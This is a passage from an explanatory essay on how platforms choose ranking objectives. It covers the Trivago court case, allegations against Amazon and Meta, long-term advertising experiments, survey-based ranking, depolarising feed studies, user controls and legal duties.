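- When the top offer wasn't the cheapest, its booking site was paying more per click than the cheapest offer's site in 95.9% of cases.

They disagreed about how much the payments mattered. The table gives their estimates of each factor's relative importance.

| Factor | Regulator's expert | Trivago's expert |
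|---|---|---|
| Payment per click | 53–59% | 34–45% |
| Price of the room | About 1% | 46–60% |

The regulator's expert trained a model to predict which offers had actually won. Trivago's expert changed the prices and payments and observed how the winner changed. Their results differed because booking sites knew that an expensive offer had little chance, so most of them offered similar prices, and the winner often depended on the payment. Trivago's expert compared this to flats in his neighbourhood. When rents are about the same, natural light seems to determine which flats people choose, but a landlord who charged far more would find no tenant. The judge accepted that the experts had answered different questions, and noted that the payments were a very significant factor under either method.

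Trivago's expert also defended the more expensive offers by pointing out that, in 85 listings he collected later, they more often included extras such as free cancellation. The algorithm didn't use information about these extras, but he suggested that booking sites pay more per click for offers that people are likely to book, so the payment indirectly reflects quality. This is plausible, and it would make revenue a proxy for what users want. The judge rejected the inference because neither expert knew how booking sites set their payments. No one had estimated whether the extras were worth the higher price, either.

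### What Trivago told people, and what it cost them

Trivago's television advertisements promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". The site displayed a higher price next to the top offer, crossed out in red and sometimes for a better category of room. From October 2017, users who hovered over a small information button could read that payments from booking sites affected the ranking. The words "How payments to us affect ranking" did not appear on the page itself until April 2019.

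The court found in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago appealed to the full court and lost that November in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), according to the regulator's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the judge imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. The regulator had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million.

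The 2022 judgment contains unusually good figures on Trivago's gains and consumers' losses. Between December 2016 and September 2019, about 93% of clicks went to top offers, including about 57 million clicks on top offers that weren't the cheapest. Trivago earned at least A$53 million more from those 57 million clicks than it would have if people had chosen the cheapest offer, or about A$1 extra per click. Consumers paid about A$30 million more for their rooms, after allowing for cancellations. The judge inferred that nearly all of them would have chosen the cheapest offer if they had understood what they were looking at.

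Trivago argued that its profit margin was only 3.25%, so it had gained about A$1.7 million. The judge thought the revenue mattered too, because Trivago spent about three-quarters of it on advertising, which brought more people to the site. Trivago apologised to Australian consumers, but the judge found no evidence that it had compensated them.

The court ordered Trivago to stop presenting top offers as the cheapest, or as better in some other way, when they weren't. The law didn't forbid ranking offers by what Trivago earned from them, so another comparison site could lawfully use the same formula if it made the role of payments clear, though people in a hurry might still click on the large green price.

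### Amazon's search results

The accusations about Amazon come from journalism and from legal claims that have yet to go to trial. In September 2019 Dana Mattioli of the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had changed its product search in ways that favoured items more profitable to the company. According to her sources, Amazon's lawyers objected to putting profit directly into the ranking formula, so engineers added variables correlated with profit. A review committee also sent back proposed changes that lowered a measure of profitability in tests.

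Such a committee can make a ranking more profitable without giving profit a weight. Suppose engineers propose ten signals that help shoppers equally, five of which raise profit and five of which lower it. If the committee approves only those that raise profit, the ranking will favour profitable products, and its weights won't show why. Amazon replied that it hadn't changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. It said profitability was one metric it considered but not a key driver of what customers saw. The first statement could still be literally true if Mattioli's account is right.

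The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a more direct accusation when it sued Amazon in September 2023. Its complaint (2023) alleged that Amazon had once prioritised relevant organic results but had since filled its shop with paid placements. Amazon staff used the word "defect" for an advertisement with little or no relevance to the shopper's search. Fortune (2023) quotes the FTC's claim that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to "[a]ccept more defects" because the advertising income exceeded the revenue lost by making shopping worse. Retail Dive reports that the FTC also claimed the practice steered shoppers towards higher-priced goods.

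If an irrelevant advertisement brings in 5 cents and costs Amazon 2 cents in lost sales, showing it makes commercial sense. The shopper's wasted time enters this calculation only if it leads to a lost sale. A fall in sales would therefore understate the harm to shoppers, since some scroll past the advertisements and still buy what they came for.

Amazon's fullest public account of its advertising is its response to a different lawsuit, from August 2026. Amazon says that its system first removes the less relevant advertisements, cutting hundreds of thousands of candidates to fewer than a thousand, then scores the rest on relevance and bid. In 2024, about 92% of the advertisements it chose in its main search format did not have the highest bid, and the average winner had roughly the 128th-highest. Amazon estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements for products they would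 consider than if it ranked by bid alone.

These figures indicate that relevance matters a good deal, but they compare advertisements only with one another. If shoppers would buy the highest bidder's lamp 1% of the time, the chosen advertiser's lamp 2% of the time and the displaced organic lamp 5% of the time, Amazon's system does twice as well as ranking by bid and still makes the page worse. Amazon also argues that its organic ranking favoured established products with many reviews, which kept newer and sometimes better ones out of sight. It gives the example of people who searched for phone cables and discovered portable chargers through advertisements. Amazon could remove advertisements for some shoppers to measure how often they help in this way and how often they are only a hindrance.

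The 2023 case also covers the Buy Box, the prominent place on a product's page from which most people buy. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports the FTC's claim that Amazon disqualifies a seller's offer from the Buy Box if it finds a lower price elsewhere. A seller who charges $40 for a lamp on Amazon and $37 on its own website might respond by raising its website price to $40. The FTC and the states suing with it say Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust. An A/B test on Amazon's site would not detect this harm, because it falls on people who shop elsewhere.

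Judge John Chun is due to hear the FTC's case against Amazon in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. That date could change, because a California judge has called the January start of another trial against Amazon unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether the later trials must move too. Both sides in the Seattle case filed responses to each other's pretrial motions on 25 November 2026.

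### Raising the price of an advertisement without changing it

In the August 2026 lawsuit, the FTC alleges that Amazon secretly raised the prices advertisers paid in its search auctions for more than seven years, and probably took tens of billions of dollars from them. The Star's *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026) reports the claims that Amazon sometimes entered its own bids and intervened in as many as 80% of auctions for sponsored products.

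Amazon describes its method as a "soft reserve", an estimate of what a placement is worth. For example, an advertiser might bid $2 when $0.90 would be enough to beat the next advertiser. If the soft reserve is $1.50, the advertiser pays $1.50. If it is $2.50, the advertiser still gets the placement and pays the full $2. Amazon says that such reserves are common in the industry and that nobody pays more than they bid.

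By this description, a soft reserve changes Amazon's revenue but not the order of items on the page. Shoppers lose only if sellers pass the cost on to them. The FTC says sellers largely did, while Amazon says the agency assumed they didn't when it estimated damages. A company can thus raise revenue at someone's expense without changing the ranking, and an audit of what users see would not detect it.

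### Meta's limits on lost revenue

Companies can also lose revenue by protecting users, and Meta apparently set a limit on how much. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion.

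Horwitz also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher ad rates as a deterrent. In an auction, the surcharge makes these advertisers less likely to win, but Meta earns more from those who still do.

The reported limit on lost revenue works like a guardrail metric, but it protects the company instead of the user. Facebook's leaders had set a similar condition in 2020, when they would accept a fix for harmful reshares only if it didn't reduce engagement much. A revenue limit is a particular problem when removing fraudulent advertisers, because the most successful scammers can afford to spend the most on advertising, so removing one of them uses up more of the limit than removing a dozen small ones.

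Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive, because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also said users' reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents are better evidence of what Meta's staff planned for than of how many scams they let through.

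### Revenue that doesn't last

Some of these practices may not even raise revenue in the long term. Greg Linden (2012), who worked at Amazon, recalls that pop-up advertisements there won their A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. The advertisements stayed up for months until staff could show that they were reducing customers' happiness and long-term revenue.

One reason for such losses is that people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes how Google measured this effect. In its experiments, some people saw more advertisements, or worse ones, over a long period. The researchers then showed everyone the same advertisements and compared how often the groups clicked, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. They also found that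 better advertisements made people more willing to click. Partly because of this work, Google halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches, which it estimated would raise revenue in the long run.

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an even longer test. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), by Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov, reports on almost 35 million listeners in nine groups, which heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The group that heard the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group that heard the fewest. More advertising led people to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made some stop altogether. The full effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have found.

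A difference of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a station raises its advertising by 10%, and people listen 4% less during a one-month test. Revenue seems to rise by 5.6% (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If listening eventually falls by 12%, revenue falls by 3.2% (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

Even with longer tests, a company's interests can differ from its users'. Heavier advertising also led more Pandora listeners to pay for an ad-free subscription. That income offset part of what Pandora lost by annoying people, so a company considering only profit would count it as a reason to annoy them.

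### When revenue and user welfare rise together

Revenue can rise without evident harm to users. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for Bing's advertisement titles that raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. The gain was large enough to set off an alarm meant to detect errors, but repeated tests confirmed it and showed no significant damage to the main measures of user experience. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, explains that Bing weighs revenue against such measures, including sessions per user, because revenue alone would favour covering the site with advertisements.

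Google's decision to show fewer advertisements seems to have helped both the company and its users. Whether another company can do the same depends on how many it already shows. Suppose a radio station's average listener would listen for 20 hours a month without advertisements, and for one hour less with each advertisement added per hour. The average listener would then hear the most advertisements each month if the station played 10 per hour, so a station playing more than 10 could cut back to 10 and increase both listening time and the total number of advertisements heard.

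| Advertisements per hour | Hours of listening | Advertisements heard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 96 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 11 | 99 |
| 8 | 12 | 96 |

If revenue is proportional to the number of advertisements heard, a station that plays 12 an hour can cut them to 10, please its listeners and earn 4% more. Cutting below 10 still benefits listeners but lowers revenue, though only slightly at first. Going from 10 to 9 reduces revenue by 1%, and people listen for 10% longer.

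This depends on listeners noticing the advertisements and being free to switch off. Trivago's users were less able to react, because someone who paid A$20 too much for a room might never find out and so would have no reason to avoid the site next time.

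## Adding surveys, user controls and limits to the objective

If a ranking score rewards the wrong thing, a company can change what the score counts. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explains that YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012 to favour videos people watch over ones they open and soon abandon. YouTube later made the same change to its search ranking and summed up the test results as "less clicking, more watching".

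Those results confirm only that the system did what its engineers designed it to do. The more informative result is that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Platform staff told Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues at a workshop that longer and more deliberate engagement does more for retention than clicks do, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) cites this result as public evidence for that claim.

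Watch time is also biased, because it can favour padded videos over concise ones. Suppose half of the people shown a one-minute video about unblocking a sink click on it and watch it all. A fifth of the people shown a padded version click on it and watch five minutes on average. The short video averages half a minute of viewing per person shown it and the padded one averages a full minute, so the padded one ranks first.

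YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019). It judged satisfaction from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it had added a metric called "quality watch time", and it now names long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its system's two goals.

Satisfaction is a poor guide when viewers can't judge what they are watching. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021) gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore also scores some videos for quality, independently of viewer satisfaction. When it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group, a gain that a three-week test would have missed.

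### Predicting survey answers

Like the Google researchers who added satisfaction to a recommender's reward, Meta trains a model to predict the survey answers it doesn't have. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for short videos:

1. Each day it picks viewing sessions at random and asks people how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
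2. It weights the answers to correct for differences between the people who respond and those who don't.
3. It reduces each answer to a yes or a no, which loses detail but removes some noise.
4. It trains a small model to predict the answer. The inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes.
5. It applies the small model to candidate videos and feeds the result into the final ranking formula, which gives likely matches a modest boost and demotes likely mismatches.

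The weighting in step 2 matters because frequent users answer more surveys. Suppose frequent and occasional users each account for half of all views, and the videos suit frequent users 80% of the time and occasional users 40% of the time. The true average is 60%. If 4% of frequent users answer and only 1% of occasional users do, the raw answers give an average of 72%. Counting each occasional user's answer four times brings it back to 60%. This weighting corrects only for traits that the company records. If people who are annoyed by a video tend to skip the survey, the average will still be too high.

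Meta compared its model with the rule of thumb it had used before to guess people's interests. Its published accuracy figures imply that about 39% of the videos were good matches, which gives roughly these numbers for every 1,000 videos:

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Good matches it found | 178 | 260 |
| Good matches it missed | 215 | 133 |
| Poor matches it took for good ones | 191 | 151 |

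The old rule was right 59.5% of the time, slightly less often than if it had labelled every video a poor match (about 61%). The new model is right 71.5% of the time, but it still misclassifies more than a quarter of the videos.

In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The company also reports better retention.

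### Which question to ask

The wording of a survey question decides what the model learns. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another Meta project, which compared three questions across 18 countries. The table shows how accurately a model predicted whether someone would come back the next day when its inputs also included that person's answer.

| Question | Accuracy |
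|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. It is also the furthest from user welfare, since someone who can't stop watching quarrels could truthfully answer "very likely". "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to what people would endorse on reflection, but it didn't help predict whether they would return. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention may therefore end up measuring habit better than value.

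Bakhshi and colleagues turned the predicted answers into an adjustment to the ranking score. If *p* is the predicted chance that a viewer would call a return likely, then:

- when *p* is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α
- when *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − *p*)
- in between, the score doesn't change

With invented values of 0.02 for α and 0.1 for β, a video with a *p* of 0.80 gains 0.02, one with 0.50 doesn't change and one with 0.18 loses 0.02. The gap between the thresholds keeps uncertain predictions from affecting the order. The team set the lower threshold so that viewers really wouldn't want more of about 60% of the demoted videos, so about two in five demotions are mistakes.

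In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to establish longer-term value for users.

### What surveys change, and what they don't

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but that others did not. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence on whether surveys help retention. Meta's two accounts now provide some, though both come from the company itself.

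The evidence is better for quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it. Facebook removed some of these scores, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years it was less active than everyone else. Quality scores seem to reduce engagement at first and increase it later, as YouTube found with tabloid-style videos.

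Surveys can also change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Using predictions of which posts people would dismiss with the small "X" in the corner cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. *USM* (2024), a paper by TikTok engineers, argues that recommenders neglect bad experiences because people give so little negative feedback, and adds predicted survey answers to limit those experiences.

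Effects on people's lives are much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, it found no difference in general wellbeing between those with its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and those without it.

Predicted survey answers are also weak evidence about any one item. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, so videos with a predicted rating one standard deviation above average get actual ratings that average only 0.2 standard deviations above. That correlation is still enough to improve average ratings over millions of views.

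Companies can also choose a survey question based on the answers they expect users to give. Platform staff described searching for wordings that produced results in line with their existing quality scores, partly because they can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial demotion. This may be a sensible way to find a good question, but the agreement is then not independent evidence that either the question or the scores are right.

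### Ranking for less hostility

Ranking by survey answers still aims to show each user what they like, but other researchers have ranked posts for their effect on how people regard their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign, without the company's help. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as polarising if it expressed at least four of them.

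The extension made no changes to people's feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feeds of some people and added more of these posts to the feeds of others, while the control groups' feeds kept their usual order. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 74% noticed no effect on their experience.

People who saw fewer polarising posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the warming effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. Seeing fewer such posts also made people less angry and sad while they were using the feed, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

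Reports differ on whether the calmer feed reduced engagement. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, covering the published version, reports that people with the calmer feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. For example, if someone used to like 4% of 100 posts and now likes 4.2% of 90, the rate has risen but the number of likes has fallen from 4 to about 3.8. Whether a platform considers this a success depends on which figure it tracks.

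### Five other rankings, for six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that followed people for longer. They invited researchers to propose new rankings, chose three and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X, again through a browser extension, with 9,386 American users. A dash in the table means the effect on affective polarisation was not significant.

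| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | – |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar material | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes | – |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both sides | – |
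| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings lowered polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt less warmth towards their own party. In recent decades, the gap has grown by about that much every two and a half years.

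The result is statistically fragile because it passed only the usual 5% threshold and the researchers had specified ten outcomes in advance. If the ten outcomes were unrelated and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be 40%. In the result's favour, all five estimates are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

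Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, a net loss of 15 seconds a day. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes help society without losing business. This is plausible for X, where the new rankings also seem to have held people's attention better.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones caused no significant decline, so it has the best overall record of the five. None of the rankings had a detectable effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

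Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment on Bluesky that limited the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Participants saw less toxic material than with an engagement-based feed, and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

The browser extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They also couldn't change what anyone posted. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because creators would have a reason to write less hostile posts. Creators might also learn to write hostile posts in a style that the classifier rates as compassionate.

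Somebody also has to decide that less hostility is good, since a hostile post can still tell voters something they need to know.

### Letting users set the weights

Users could make such decisions themselves. MySky, a feed for Bluesky, lets them adjust the formula. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describe sliders for where posts come from, such as followed accounts or popular posts, and for how much "engaging" and "constructive" count in the ranking. More than 60,000 people use the feed each day.

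If the sliders work as weights in a sum, users can choose for themselves the trade-off that a company normally chooses for everyone. MySky's developers still decide what counts as constructive, so users control the weights but not the predictions.

Most people never use such controls, so the ranking they get depends on the default objective. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on most platforms, only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts. At Meta, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

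On 13 October 2026, Meta reduced the effort by letting Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) explains that a language model interprets these instructions and that the feed can change within the same session. Facebook combines the instructions with its existing signals.

Software can also remind people to give instructions. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that detects patterns in what someone watches and suggests preferences. If a person dislikes a video-game clip after watching several, Compass might offer to show fewer. It then removes and inserts videos. It also simulates clicks and viewing to teach YouTube's recommender the preference, because the recommender learns from behaviour.

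Over ten days, 49.3% of the videos in Compass users' feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% for people who had to start the process themselves. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others 0.14 times, which would fit one change among seven people. The study's 15 participants are too few to show how well Compass would work for people in general, but the difference in how often people used the controls is unlikely to be due to chance.

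### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose a woman asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts 0.04 from their scores. A flood video drops from 0.06 to 0.02, below a recipe at 0.04. A month later, a river floods near her sister's house, and she watches every report she can find. The system now predicts that she is much more interested in floods and raises the video's score to 0.10 before the subtraction. The final score is 0.06, so the video ranks above the recipe again, and it may stay there long after the flood is over.

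A fixed penalty subtracted from an item's score can be outweighed as predicted engagement grows, even though the user hasn't cancelled her instruction. A filter would still exclude the item, but it might also hide reports she needs. Trattner therefore distinguishes a request to see less of something, which the system may adapt over time, from an explicit pause, which should last for the stated period unless the user changes it. A pause on recommendations needn't stop her from searching for news of the flood.

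Many instructions are meant to override behaviour. Someone who asks for fewer video-game clips because he watches too many will probably watch the next one too, and a system that treats this as a change of mind defeats the purpose of his request. But people also change their minds and forget what they asked for, which is the argument for giving behaviour priority over instructions. The system can't tell these cases apart from behaviour alone, so it would have to ask the user, as Compass does when it is unsure whether a video fits a preference.

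### Legal duties

The law has so far regulated what platforms explain and offer to users more than what they optimise. According to Trattner, Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour).

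Neither article sets a weight. A platform can explain that it considers replies and viewing time without saying how much each counts. It can also pursue engagement without profiling, for instance by showing everyone the posts with the most comments. That feed would show quarrels to all users, though it would no longer learn which of them find quarrels hard to resist.

Australia proposed a similar choice in 2026. Under its "my feed, my way" plan, people could opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see mainly posts from friends, family and pages they follow. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations. Fewer may do so in practice, since research on Twitter found that between 1% and 10% of users left its ranked feed.

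An opt-out leaves the objective unchanged for users who don't opt out. Meta's agreement with the American states also leaves the objective unchanged, but its time limits for teenagers apply by default.

### Another proxy each time

Survey answers, "constructive" scores and written instructions are also proxies. A critic could say that each correction only gives creators and learning systems a new target to optimise, and the example of the flat-Earth viewer supports this criticism.

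The usual reply is that several imperfect signals are harder to exploit than one. Suppose one video in 100 gets more viewing time than it deserves, and one in 100 gets better survey answers than it deserves. If the two faults are unrelated, only one video in 10,000 has both. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues report that posts that appeal to varied audiences tend to be of higher quality, perhaps because a trick that works on one group often fails on another.

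A plain weighted sum can lose this protection, because enough viewing time makes up for bad survey answers. Multiplying the two signals or setting a minimum for each preserves it. Even then, a search through a million videos would find about 100 with both faults, so extra signals let a company optimise harder before things go wrong but don't remove the danger.

The survey model's faults may also be related to the main model's, because Meta's survey model takes the main model's predictions as inputs. If those inputs are the same for a video people enjoy and one they regret, the survey model can't distinguish the two either.

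Random surveys have one advantage over likes and reports, because nobody can volunteer to answer them. If a platform surveys one view in 1,000, 500 people who agree to promote a video can give it 500 likes but will answer an average of only 0.5 surveys. Organised groups already report posts strategically, and some platforms limit how much such reports count.

A company can also leave one survey question out of the ranking objective and use it only to check results. For example, Meta trains a system to predict whether videos match people's interests. Higher ratings on that measure are weaker evidence of success than better answers to a question the system wasn't trained on, such as whether people were glad the next morning that they had watched. However, the more the company relies on that question to decide what to launch, the more it also becomes a target for optimisation.
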